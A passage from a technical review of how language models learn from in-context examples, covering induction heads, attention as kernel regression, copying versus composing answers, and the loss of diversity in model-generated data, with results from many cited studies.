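After "sat", the same steps make "on" more likely, then "the", and so on through the sentence. A single layer is not enough for this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the earlier "sat" and the second "cat" initially share no information, so the second "cat" has nothing to match until a head has marked "sat" as following "cat". When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that heads could also match on the preceding token, one-layer models could copy this way too.

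The copying procedure does not depend on what the tokens mean, so it also works on random strings. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, gave models 50 random strings of tokens followed by the opening of one of them, so that only copying could produce the right continuation. In a model with 162 million parameters, the training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and then rose sharply at around 15 billion.

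However, literal matching cannot pick out the *nearest* demonstration. The plural prompt ends with "hat →", and an arrow also precedes each of the four outputs, so a head that matched only the arrow would divide its attention among "cats", "dogs", "cups" and "pens". It can single out "cats" only if it also matches on the noun before the arrow and treats "cat" as similar to "hat".

Olsson and colleagues found attention heads that make approximate matches. They gave a 13-billion-parameter model lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colons, one head put about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier positions, often skipping lines that shared a word but belonged to another category. The same head also copied random sequences literally.

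Earlier work suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, but its evidence for large models was mainly correlational. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested this in 12 models by disabling different heads. They compared induction heads with "function-vector heads", whose output encodes the task. Adding that output to a model's computation can make it perform the task without demonstrations. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while leaving function-vector heads intact had about as little effect as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy substantially.

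The two papers disagree largely because they measured different things. Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th, while Yin and Steinhardt scored answers to tasks with ten demonstrations. The two kinds of head are also related, since Yin and Steinhardt saw some induction heads turn into function-vector heads during training, but never the reverse. Still, a model may not need to do much copying to learn a task from examples. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a training method that gives no credit for tokens an induction head could predict. The resulting models had fewer and weaker induction heads but still learned tasks whose answers were not in the prompt.

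### Attention as a weighted average

What an attention head adds to a token's vector is a weighted average. The token has a query vector q, and each position i that it can attend to has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. With vectors of length d, the head computes

$$\text{output} = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}.$$

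The better a key matches the query, the larger its weight, and the weights add up to one. As *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) notes, this is a form of kernel regression, a statistical method from 1964. Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input x by averaging the known outputs $y_i$, weighted by a measure of similarity K:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_i K(x, x_i)}.$$

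Suppose the demonstrations are 1 → 2, 2 → 4 and 3 → 6, and the test input is 10. Doubling gives 20. For the average, let similarity fall off with distance as $K = \exp(-|x - x_i|)$. The three demonstrations are at distances of 9, 8 and 7, so their weights come to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and the prediction is

$$0.09 \times 2 + 0.24 \times 4 + 0.67 \times 6 \approx 5.2.$$

No choice of K can give a prediction above 6, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. If similarity falls off three times as fast with distance, the prediction rises to 5.9. In the limit of ever faster falloff, all the weight goes to the nearest demonstration, and the method copies its output, 6. With this K, a test input of 1,000 gets the same prediction as 10, because only the differences between the three distances matter.

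When the outputs are words instead of numbers, the average becomes a weighted vote. Each demonstration adds weight to its own output in proportion to its similarity to the test input, so a word such as "hats" gets no weight if no demonstration contains it.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, tested how well such a vote describes a real model. For each attention head in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, they averaged the labels of the demonstrations in a film-review task, weighting each label by the attention the head gave to its demonstration. For some heads in the middle layers, the result agreed with GPT-J's own answer up to 89.2% of the time. The task has only two labels and both appear in the prompt, so it could not show whether GPT-J can go beyond the outputs shown. Han and colleagues also point out that a weighted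 average, like the Bayesian formula, ignores the order of the demonstrations and does not explain why random labels have little effect.

### Why deeper networks can go beyond the outputs shown

The limit of 6 applies to a single average of the raw outputs. In a deep network, a head averages whatever earlier layers have computed, and later layers can transform the result. An early layer could divide each output by its input, giving 2 for all three demonstrations. Any weighted average of these values is also 2, and a later layer could multiply it by the test input to get 20. This example only illustrates what depth allows, but transformers trained on regression problems do learn to fit functions to the examples in a prompt.

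Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, found a mechanism of this kind in ordinary language models. Their prompts contained sums that were all one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=", where the answer that fits the pattern is 7. The main test used numbers up to 999 and excluded any case where the expected answer had already appeared as an output, so copying could never succeed. All six models improved with more demonstrations, and the best, Llama-3 8B and Phi-4, were nearly perfect with eight.

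Ye and colleagues then traced the computation in Gemma-2 9B, which closely resembles an induction head's. At the equals sign in "1+1=", the model has already computed 2, but the prompt continues with 3. Heads that attend to the previous token register the discrepancy at the position of the 3. At the final equals sign, heads in later layers attend back to the earlier answers, as an induction head would, but they pass on "add one" rather than a particular number.

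Several heads each supply part of this function. One raises the probability of the number just above the ordinary sum, while another lowers the probability of the number just below it. With 16 demonstrations and single-digit numbers, Gemma-2 was right 86% of the time. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six of these heads with their outputs on ordinary sums, accuracy fell to 0% and the model went back to ordinary addition every time. Replacing six random heads made little difference. A head can therefore attend to an earlier answer without copying it, because its effect depends on the information it takes from that position.

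### The copying effect

In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) described a "copying effect", in which a model tends to give the label of the demonstration most similar to the test input. To measure it, they had models judge whether customer reviews were positive or negative, and put the test review itself among the demonstrations, sometimes with the right label and sometimes with the wrong one.

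| Label on the identical demonstration | GPT-J gave the same label | GPT-NeoX gave the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Wrong | 73.9% | 81.7% |

The second row, where the planted label is wrong, is better evidence of copying, because a model can match a right label just by judging the review correctly. GPT-J agreed with the wrong label 74% of the time. With ordinary demonstrations it labelled about 84% of these reviews correctly, so it would have agreed with the wrong label only about 16% of the time if it had ignored the planted label.

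The scoring method probably made copying easier. The researchers compared how probable each label made the review's text, rather than asking for a label directly. Since the prompt contained that exact text after the planted label, even literal pattern-matching would favour that label.

Copying also limits the finding that random labels do little harm. Lyu and colleagues confirmed this for demonstrations drawn at random, but when they chose the demonstrations most similar to each test input, random labels lowered accuracy significantly. The model gives little weight to distant examples and more to close ones, so a wrong label on a close example can decide the answer.

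Their own method built demonstrations for tasks without labelled data by finding sentences similar to the input in a large collection of text and giving them random labels. For GPT-J on the customer reviews, this reduced accuracy from 73.2% with no demonstrations to 62.1%. To discourage copying, they replaced each similar sentence with the one next to it in the source text, and labelled the demonstrations with synonyms of the possible answers, such as "good" and "bad" for "great" and "terrible". Accuracy rose to 80.1%.

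GPT-J and GPT-NeoX are old models with 6 and 20 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Classification is also a poor test of whether a model copies, because similar inputs usually have the same label.

### When copying and composing give different answers

The made-up-word task from the October 2026 study by Yang and colleagues avoids this problem. In the earlier example, "wug-or-nak" is the right word for many big wugs, and "wug-or-um" copies the ending from the word for one big zud. A full prompt has 14 example lines. Eight show the endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many" separately, with two lines for each. Six show three of the four combinations, also with two lines for each, and the question asks for the fourth. The words and endings change with every prompt, so a model cannot have memorised them.

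Let $p_r$ be the probability that the model gives to the right form and $p_c$ the probability it gives to the copied one. The score is

$$P(\text{copy}) = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_r}.$$

It compares only these two answers. A model that gives 6% to the copied form, 2% to the right one and 92% to everything else has a P(copy) of 0.75. Yang and colleagues therefore also recorded how often the right form ranked first among the four possible pairs of endings, where chance is 25%, and how often the model wrote it with no options to choose from. Seven of the 17 models show the range, from those that copy to those that compose the right form from its parts:

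| Model | P(copy) | Right form ranks first | Writes the right form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.91 | 3% | 1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.86 | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02 | 95% | 72% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.58 | 11% | 1% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% |

A model can have a low P(copy) without having mastered the task. When OLMo-2 7B wrote freely, it rarely produced the copied form, but 63% of its answers had one ending instead of two.

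Across the 17 models, size does not separate those that copy from those that don't, but within the Qwen2.5 family P(copy) falls steadily from 0.86 at half a billion parameters to 0.02 at seven billion. The five Pythia models show no such trend. Training on more text is not sufficient to end the copying either. Pythia's pretraining ended at 300 billion tokens, but OLMoE still favoured the copied form after about 5 trillion.

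To find out which part of the prompt determined the answer, Yang and colleagues prevented the model from attending to selected words when it answered. They blocked either the conflicting ending in the closest example ("-um" above) or the requested value in the question ("many"). In Pythia 2.8B, the copied form was about eight times as probable as the right one, but blocking the conflicting ending made the right form about 13 times as probable as the copied one. In Qwen3 8B, the right form was several thousand times as probable as the copied one, but blocking "many" made the copied form about four times as probable as the right one. The researchers say that the part of the prompt whose blocking has the larger effect "controls" the answer. That part is the closest example in models that copy and the question in models that compose.

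### The order in which composition develops

OLMo-2 7B's developers released many intermediate versions from its pretraining, which allowed Yang and colleagues to date each change:

| Pretraining tokens | What the model has begun to do |
|---|---|
| 11 billion | Repeat the new word at the start of its answer |
| 76 billion | Give the right ending for "big" or "small" alone |
| 224 billion | Write combinations that the prompt shows |
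| 338 billion | Give the right ending for "one" or "many" alone |
| 336–630 billion | Depend more on the question than on the closest example |
| about 1.5 trillion | Rank the missing combination first more often than chance |
| about 3.6 trillion | Write the missing combination without being given options |

The threshold for the last row is a success rate of only 15%. On a fresh set of prompts, accuracy passed chance at about 1.8 trillion tokens instead of 1.5 trillion, still long after the model had come to depend mainly on the question. For hundreds of billions of tokens before accuracy rose, the model could also perform the separate parts of the task but did no better than guessing on the missing combination, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the earlier changes.

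In OLMo-3 7B and Comma, a model from another developer, control shifted to the question before accuracy rose, as in OLMo-2 7B. In an older OLMo model, accuracy rose before control had settled on the question. The two changes came at about the same time in OLMo-2 7B when the prompts used short codes in place of word endings. The order also did not appear when the researchers fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B directly on the task. This order seems to be common in pretraining but not necessary for learning to compose.

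### Why less copying does not produce the right answer

Disabling the attention heads that promote a copied answer does not necessarily stop a model from preferring that answer. Yang and colleagues tried several ways of doing this. In one, they continued pretraining a small model, SmolLM2-360M, with a penalty on the ten heads that contributed most to the copied answer. The share of attention these heads gave to the conflicting ending fell from about a third to less than 1%, but the copied form remained slightly more probable than the right one, and the model never wrote the missing combination.

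They also disrupted the 16 strongest induction heads in two Pythia models, which mostly damaged copying that had been useful. In the final version of Pythia 2.8B, accuracy fell from 81% to 56% on combinations already in the prompt and rose only from 5% to 11% on missing combinations.

Another experiment helps explain why. The researchers replaced the model's internal representation of the requested value with one from a prompt that asked for the other value, such as "one" instead of "many". Pythia models wrote the newly requested combination 59–69% of the time if the prompt had shown it, but at most 8% of the time if it had not. Qwen3 8B wrote combinations that the prompt had not shown 91% of the time. So the Pythia models registered the request but could not build a form that the prompt did not already contain, and removing a competing answer does not give them that ability.

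Yang and colleagues trained the larger SmolLM2-1.7B to combine word endings by continuing its pretraining for a billion tokens, with 3% of the text replaced by artificial documents that define endings and then require combinations of them. P(copy) fell from 0.82 to less than 0.01, and the model wrote the missing form 99.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% after continued pretraining on ordinary text alone. Real passages that define a term and later use it worked no better than ordinary text.

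Artificial documents worked about as well for SmolLM2-360M when every combination they required had already appeared with a different word. The model seems to have needed practice at answering questions with temporary definitions, not specifically practice at missing combinations.

The improvement was fairly specific to the type of task. Five models with seven or eight billion parameters learned the made-up-word task almost perfectly from such documents, but did not generally improve on other tests of combining familiar parts. OLMo-2 7B lost 17 to 22 percentage points on SCAN, a test that turns commands into sequences of actions. A different set of exercises, which a language model wrote from real documents, raised SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy with made-up category labels by 17.6, 17.2 and 3.7 points on three unfamiliar datasets, but left P(copy) on the made-up-word task unchanged.

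### How the choice of training examples affects copying

Developers can also fine-tune a model on prompts that contain demonstrations, so that it learns to use them. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) show that the outcome depends on how those demonstrations relate to the input the model must answer. They fine-tuned four models with one to eight billion parameters, using up to five demonstrations per prompt. The tasks were translating English into four languages, turning everyday questions into database queries, and converting requests in three languages into a formal notation.

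When they chose the training demonstrations at random, the models learned the task but largely stopped using the prompt. Their accuracy was almost the same whether the demonstrations at test time were unrelated to the test input or nearly identical to it. For closely related demonstrations, they did worse than models fine-tuned with no demonstrations at all. Choosing the most similar demonstrations for every training input caused the reverse problem. These models made good use of related demonstrations but were generally weaker without them. (The database task was an exception, because its pool of examples was so small that even the "most similar" ones were often unrelated.)

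In some of the second group's mistakes, the model copied a demonstration's translation. A model translating into Lithuanian was given a sentence about adverse reactions in clinical trials and repeated the translation from a demonstration about the lactose in a tablet. A model translating into Tamil was given a sentence about the Iraq Study Group's report and repeated the translation from a demonstration about a fire at a prison in Iraq. The two sentences shared only the word "Iraq".

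Malu and colleagues followed these tendencies through training with three probes. Let $\hat{y}_C$ be the model's output with a set of demonstrations C, and $\hat{y}_\varnothing$ its output with none. The first probe measures how much the model relies on its weights, as the average similarity between its outputs with random demonstrations and with none:

$$\text{in-weights score} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{sim}(\hat{y}_C, \hat{y}_\varnothing)\right].$$

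For the second, one demonstration is a paraphrase of the test input with the correct output, and the rest are random. The score compares the model's output with each demonstration's output $y_j$, and gives more weight to demonstrations whose inputs are more similar to the test input x:

$$\text{in-context score} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_j K(x, x_j)\,\text{sim}(\hat{y}_C, y_j)}{\sum_j K(x, x_j)}\right].$$

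The third probe shuffles the outputs in that same prompt, so that every input has the wrong one. A model that goes by the similarity of the inputs should now give the output attached to the paraphrase, at position i*, even though it is wrong. The copy score is the output's greatest similarity to any of the others:

$$\text{copy score} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i \neq i^*} \text{sim}(\hat{y}_C, y_i)\right].$$

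With random demonstrations, the in-weights score rose during training while the in-context score steadily fell. With similar demonstrations, the in-context score stayed steady or rose, but the model had the lowest in-weights score and the highest copy score of the three training methods.

The copy score can overstate copying, because the correct output is still somewhere in the shuffled prompt, and a model that ignores the demonstrations and translates well will also produce text that overlaps with the prompt. This overlap is unlikely to explain the result, because the models with the highest copy scores relied least on their weights. Malu and colleagues treat the shuffled prompts as a stress test, since no such prompt occurs in training or normal use. They also note that training on similar demonstrations may not consistently increase copying on real datasets.

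Their remedy is to train on a mixture of prompts. Half have random demonstrations, a quarter have the most similar ones, and a quarter have one chosen for similarity and the rest at random. In a tenth of the prompts of the first two types, a paraphrase of the input with its correct output replaces one of the demonstrations. The resulting models were among the best at every level of similarity and kept both in-weights and in-context scores high without increasing copying.

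The case for mixing prompts of different types is stronger than that for mixing demonstrations within a single prompt. In principle, a prompt with one relevant demonstration among several irrelevant ones should keep a model from learning to copy indiscriminately from all-similar prompts and ignore all-random ones. But when Malu and colleagues removed the paraphrases from their method, a simple blend of all-similar and all-random prompts did just as well on the tasks they compared. The paraphrases made a clearer difference, because without them accuracy fell on test inputs that had a near-duplicate among the demonstrations. But a method has to use them sparingly. When the researchers added paraphrases of every training input to the pool and always chose the most similar demonstrations, every prompt contained a near-copy of the answer, and accuracy dropped sharply on inputs without a close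 match.

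## Why does newly generated text resemble the examples it was given?

Word endings and translations have right answers, so a model that copies a demonstration usually makes a visible mistake. Copying is harder to notice when the prompt is more open. A company might show a model three customer complaints and ask for a thousand more to train a classifier, or a teacher might show it three exam questions and ask for a new set. Each output may be acceptable by itself, and the repetition becomes clear only when someone reads the whole collection and finds the same few dozen complaints in different words.

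Developers have generated data from seed examples since at least 2022, when a method called Self-Instruct started from 175 human-written tasks. It showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time and had it write new ones, discarded any whose wording overlapped too much with an existing task, and added the rest to the pool of tasks. In *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024) found that many methods still get their variety by starting from many seed examples, and that most optimise only the quality of the outputs.

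### What an ideal generator would do

Suppose the teacher's three questions are all about photosynthesis. Given those examples, suppose there is a 60% chance that the teacher wants questions on photosynthesis, a 30% chance that any plant biology will do, and a 10% chance that the test covers all of introductory biology. Over 100 separate sessions, an ideal generator would assume the topic is photosynthesis about 60 times, plant biology about 30 times and introductory biology about 10 times.

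Fu, Wakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Transformers Are Provably Optimal In-Context Generators*, develop this idea mathematically for diffusion transformers, which produce outputs such as images by removing noise step by step. Their target is the same average over tasks, weighted by the posterior, that appears in the Bayesian account of in-context learning. The generator draws samples from this average instead of settling on one task or one answer. They prove that its expected error is at most twice that of the best possible generator, and they split the error of any real generator as follows:

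$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat{P}, P_\theta) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat{P}, P_D) + \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_D, P_\theta).$$

Here $\hat{P}$ is the distribution of the real generator's outputs, $P_D$ is the ideal distribution given the examples D, and $P_\theta$ is the distribution for the task the user had in mind. TV, the total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outputs. As with the Bayes gap and the posterior variance, better pretraining can reduce only the first term on the right. The second term is the uncertainty that the examples leave, and it shrinks only as the number of examples n grows. For the tasks in the proof, it shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n / n}$, so halving it takes somewhat more than four times as many examples. The theorem does not cover language models.

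A generator that always chose the most likely reading of the examples would write all 100 questions about photosynthesis. As in the billing email example, a few similar examples can make a narrow reading the most likely one, and few questions fit a narrow reading except the examples and their close variants. If the generator also favours the most typical question within that reading, it will produce near-copies. The set fails because it lacks broader questions. A single question close to the examples doesn't indicate failure, since the ideal generator would write plenty of those too.

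The model's questions can become even narrower over a long session. Each question it writes becomes part of the prompt for the next, so if the prompt starts with three questions on photosynthesis and the model writes another, the prompt then contains four. If the model treats its own outputs as further evidence about the task, by Bayes' rule it will become more confident that the task is only about photosynthesis.

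### Sameness without any examples

Outputs can also be alike because the model tends to produce the same few answers whatever the prompt contains. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) had GPT-5-mini write five exam questions on introductory biology and computer science in each of 200 separate conversations, with no examples in the prompt. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. The figure was 8.4% when the model wrote creative-writing prompts and 4% when it wrote ideas for sustainable packaging.

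The batches were independent and the prompt did not change, so the model had the same probabilities in batch 200 as in batch 1, although the paper describes the result as a progressive loss of diversity. The 34% measures how concentrated those probabilities are. The model is likely to produce so few different exam questions that about a third of 250 new ones repeat an earlier one.

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) ran the most useful experiment for locating the sameness, reported in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*. They asked 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions for ten fitness product ideas each, one at a time, with the earlier ideas in view. In two further conditions, each session had a persona, a short description of someone whose perspective the model should take. The "creative" personas were fitness entrepreneurs, and the "ordinary" ones were drawn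 at random from a large public collection. A model then sorted every idea by area of fitness, psychological need and type of product, using a total of 28 categories that allowed 810 combinations.

| Who generated the ideas | Different combinations in all ideas | Categories covered by ten first ideas | New categories per further idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 14.3 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 89 | 8.7 | 1.02 |
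| GPT-4o, creative personas | 164 | 12.3 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 208 | 14.1 | 0.88 |

The first idea in a session has no earlier ideas to anchor on, so overlap among first ideas reflects the model's general preferences. GPT-4o's first ideas overlapped much more than people's. Within a session, people and GPT-4o without a persona added new categories at the same rate, about one per idea out of a possible three. The gap between them therefore came almost entirely from their first ideas. Newer models have not closed the gap. Ten first ideas from GPT-5.6 Sol covered only 4.2 categories, compared with the three that ten identical ideas would have covered.

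Deng and colleagues used categories because the usual measure of similarity can reflect wording rather than meaning. That measure turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its content, and compares the lists. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit scored only 0.37 for similarity, while a model's smart kettlebell and smart jump rope, which shared sensors, tracking and an app, scored 0.71. The gap between people and GPT-4o looked two to three times as large with embeddings as with categories. Lingo and Chhajer also used embeddings to identify near-duplicates, so their percentages are less certain than their finding that outputs repeat.

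Even the layout of a prompt can reduce variety. *The Price of Format* (2025) tested prompts that contained no examples of the desired text, comparing a bare instruction with versions that used a chat template, the fixed layout that marks who is speaking. The bare instruction gave the most varied output, and plain-text labels for the user and the assistant alone lowered variety substantially.

Individual outputs can be good even when they resemble one another. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026), potential customers rated ideas for student products that cost less than $50. GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as people's to rank in the top 10%, but they were less diverse as a set. The researchers found the same loss of diversity when they reanalysed data from three earlier studies.

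### Can experiments separate anchoring from general preference?

A clean test would generate three collections with the same model: one with no examples, one with a fixed set of examples and one with a different set. If the model anchors on its examples, the two collections generated with examples should each shift towards the set in their own prompt. If the cause is a general preference for certain outputs, those outputs should recur in all three collections. The comparison must also hold quality constant, because incoherent text is varied too, and examples often improve quality as well as changing variety.

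Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo write 3,000 texts for every label in ten classification tasks, either from instructions alone or with a few real texts as examples. The texts written with examples were generally more varied than those written without, though less varied than real data. This appears to be evidence against anchoring, the idea that examples keep a model's output close to them.

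However, each prompt had its own random selection of examples from a pool containing 10% of the real training data, so the collection as a whole would be varied even if each output stayed close to the examples in its own prompt. To measure quality, Li and colleagues trained classifiers on the generated texts and tested them on real ones. Including examples in the prompts raised the average macro-F1, a score that gives every label equal weight, by about ten points. For detecting humour, one classifier scored 56.0% when trained on texts generated from instructions alone, 86.9% on those generated from examples and 97.0% on real texts. For film reviews, the examples made almost no difference (81.2% without them and 81.1% with them).

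Outputs can be very close to their examples without being close to one another, provided that each has a different example. Rewriting is the extreme case, with one real example for every output. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) had Gemini Pro 1.5 remove offensive content from 100,000 pairs of messages from a 4chan discussion board while keeping the rest. They also had the model write 100,000 conversations without source texts. The average overlap in two-word sequences between pairs of texts was 0.0037 for the originals, 0.0038 for the rewritten versions and 0.012 for the invented conversations, which also formed dense clusters of similar texts. Part of this difference may come from subject matter, since nobody asked for invented conversations in the style of 4chan.

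When a model has only a handful of examples in total, it has less variety to draw on. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) gave models one, two or three examples and measured the distance between the distributions of generated and human texts. The examples usually reduced this distance only slightly. The exception was Llama 8B on stories and news summaries, where its output had been unusually far from human writing and the examples brought it much closer. On transcripts of speech, the same model was closer to human text with one example than with two or three. This measure combines style with variety, so it cannot show whether the outputs became more like those particular examples.

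None of these experiments swaps one fixed handful of examples for another of equal quality. They establish the general preference well, because it appears even in prompts with no examples. The evidence for anchoring in open-ended writing comes more from copying in tasks with right answers, and from how earlier text narrows a session. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, for example, ordinary personas made the first ideas more varied, but the persona stayed in the prompt, and each session then explored less than one without a persona.

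### Fixation in people

Psychologists and design researchers have long studied a similar effect in people, called design fixation. Deng and colleagues review experiments in which product developers who looked at existing products came up with fewer and less novel ideas. In another experiment, participants borrowed from examples even after the researchers told them not to.

A model's output can also resemble an example because the person writing the prompt borrowed from it. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024) showed participants an example design and let some of them use an image generator. Those with the generator were more fixated on the example. They wrote prompts averaging 3.5 words, often copied from the design brief or based on the example, such as "kind loving caring robot". The resulting images were conceptually similar to the example in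 44% of cases.

In *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) attribute fixation in people to preconceived ideas and in models mainly to imbalances in the training data. Their experiment cannot test this explanation, because they observed ten novice designers making office chairs with ChatGPT and Midjourney and did not vary the examples. The table suggests that their contrast between people and models is too sharp, since people and GPT-4o narrowed to the same extent once a session was under way, although probably for different reasons.

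GPT-4o and people responded differently to instructions meant to make their ideas more varied. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct from one another, and only then expand them into full ideas. This raised the number of new categories per idea from 1.02 to 1.35. A similar procedure left the figure for people almost unchanged, at 1.04. However, people had to make each idea as different as possible from its own first version, which need not make the ten ideas more different from one another.

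### Which remedies work?

One remedy is to tell the model not to copy. Li and colleagues did this in their prompts with examples, adding that the model "cannot simply modify or rewrite" them. They did not run the same prompts without the instruction, so its effect is unknown. General appeals for originality have had limited success. In *NoveltyBench* (2025), telling models that they were producers of unique answers hardly increased variety. In *IDEAFix* (2026), asking models to "think outside the box" made their ideas reliably but only moderately more novel. Surprising keywords also helped, but neither approach stopped the models from returning to the same familiar solutions.

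Changing where each session starts works better. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, using ordinary personas raised the number of combinations from 89 to 208, the same as for people. With both personas and the revision step, 83 sessions produced 240 combinations, compared with 196 from 83 people. With GPT-4o, personas of famous entrepreneurs were less useful than those of random strangers, presumably because the model associates the entrepreneurs with overlapping ideas. The difference was smaller with GPT-5.6 Sol.

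Listing topics first is a similar technique. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, had a model write a list of topics, then gave it one random topic from the list and several real stories for each new story. Longer lists produced more varied wording, but a measure of the difference between generated and real stories also rose, from 2.45 for the least varied collection to 3.02 for the most varied. Because the model had invented the topics, a longer list could move its stories further from the real ones as well as from the topics it uses most often.

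A model can also avoid repeating itself if its prompt includes its earlier outputs. In *NoveltyBench*, three models gave answers about as varied as those the researchers had written by hand when each model's prompt included its previous answers and required a new one. GPT-4o's sessions on fitness products also included its earlier ideas but did not ask for different ones, and the ideas became less varied. Earlier outputs can apparently serve either as demonstrations or as a list of things to avoid, depending on the instruction.

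For collections too large to fit in one prompt, Lingo and Chhajer stored every accepted idea and rejected any new one whose embedding was too similar to a stored one. Repetition inevitably fell to zero, because the filter and the measure used the same threshold. The filter's rejection rate is better evidence. It rejected 30.1% of Claude Haiku 4.5's packaging ideas when the prompt stayed the same, but 11.0% when the prompts listed recent ideas, overused themes and neglected categories, and rotated through strategies such as reversing a common assumption. For GPT-5-mini's exam questions, the rate fell from 15.5% to 8.1%.

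Filtering alone cannot supply ideas that the model never produces. After 200 batches of packaging ideas, the filter alone left nine clusters of related ideas, while the full method left 17 or 18, though the filter had only one run and the number of clusters depends heavily on the settings. Some developers instead vary the random seed, the number that starts the sampling process, and pool the results. Lingo and Chhajer did this with three seeds and removed the duplicates. On their measure of the novelty remaining in the last batch, the pool scored 21.6% and the full method averaged 23.6%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

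Generating more ideas is a cruder method, but it helps. Terwiesch and colleagues found that coverage kept rising between 100 and 1,000 ideas and almost reached the human level, although the model still had difficulty reaching some areas that people had explored. Pooling ideas from different companies' models also increased diversity.

### Temperature and training

Many users turn first to the temperature, a setting that makes improbable tokens more likely. If a token has probability $p_i$ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is

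$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose a model naming a product gives "smart" a probability of 90% and "folding" 5%, and spreads the other 5% evenly over 500 words that make no sense there. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers "smart" to about 15% and "folding" to 3.6%, while the senseless words together rise to 81%. Developers often exclude the least probable tokens to prevent this, but doing so also excludes rare words that make sense. The temperature also applies equally to tokens that decide the idea and tokens that decide only the phrasing.

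In line with this, Deng and colleagues found that a higher temperature did not close the gap between GPT-4o and people. Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, examined the effect of temperature in more detail using computer programs. They compared the structure of programs that passed all tests, so new variable names and broken code did not count as variety. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference between a Qwen3 model's solutions to the same problem rose from 0.072 at a temperature of 0.8 to 0.175 at 2.6, the temperature at which the model solved the most problems within 100 attempts. A higher temperature can therefore change more than wording, at least in code, but near 3.0 the model no longer reliably produced valid programs.

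Training for variety had a larger effect. For each problem, Fithian and colleagues had the model write five solutions in a row, each time showing it the earlier ones and asking for something different. They then fine-tuned the model on all five solutions with the earlier attempts removed from the prompt, so it learned to produce any of them from the problem alone. The structural difference rose to 0.264, still at a temperature of 0.8, and the share of problems solved within 100 attempts rose from 85.1% to 96.0%. Fine-tuning on five solutions that the model had written independently raised that share by only 0.7 points, so the gain came from the request to differ rather than the extra training. The share solved on a single attempt fell slightly, from 75.7% to 73.5%.

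## What happens when the test input is unlike the examples in the prompt?

A test input can differ from the demonstrations in the prompt, and the task can differ from everything in the pretraining data. To study unfamiliar inputs, researchers give language models artificial puzzles and make the inputs steadily less like the demonstrations. Unfamiliar tasks are harder to study because nobody knows exactly which tasks a web-scale corpus contains, so most of the evidence about them comes from small transformers that researchers train from scratch.

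### Moving the test inputs away from the demonstrations

In one of the largest tests of unfamiliar inputs, de Wynter collected 1.89 million predictions each from GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. The nine tasks come from computer science, and most use strings of arbitrary symbols, so a model has to rely on the demonstrations rather than on the meanings of words. Eight of the tasks have yes-or-no answers. The prompts contained 0 to 100 demonstrations.

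A small random process generates the inputs for each task by moving between states and writing symbols as it goes. Changing its probabilities changes what a typical input looks like but not the rule for answering, so this is a covariate shift. de Wynter measures the distance between the demonstrations' distribution P and the test distribution Q as

$$\delta = \max_s |P(s) - Q(s)|,$$

the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to the same event s. Suppose the process follows a zero with a one 20% of the time in the demonstrations and 65% of the time in the test inputs. If no other probability differs by more, δ is 0.45. Each task had five test sets, at distances of 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85.

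The table gives the best accuracy for each task. The average covers the four models, or fewer where the prompt was too long for some of them. The baselines are older machine-learning methods.

| Task | Best average | Demonstrations at that point | Best single model | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 50 | 96% | 87% |
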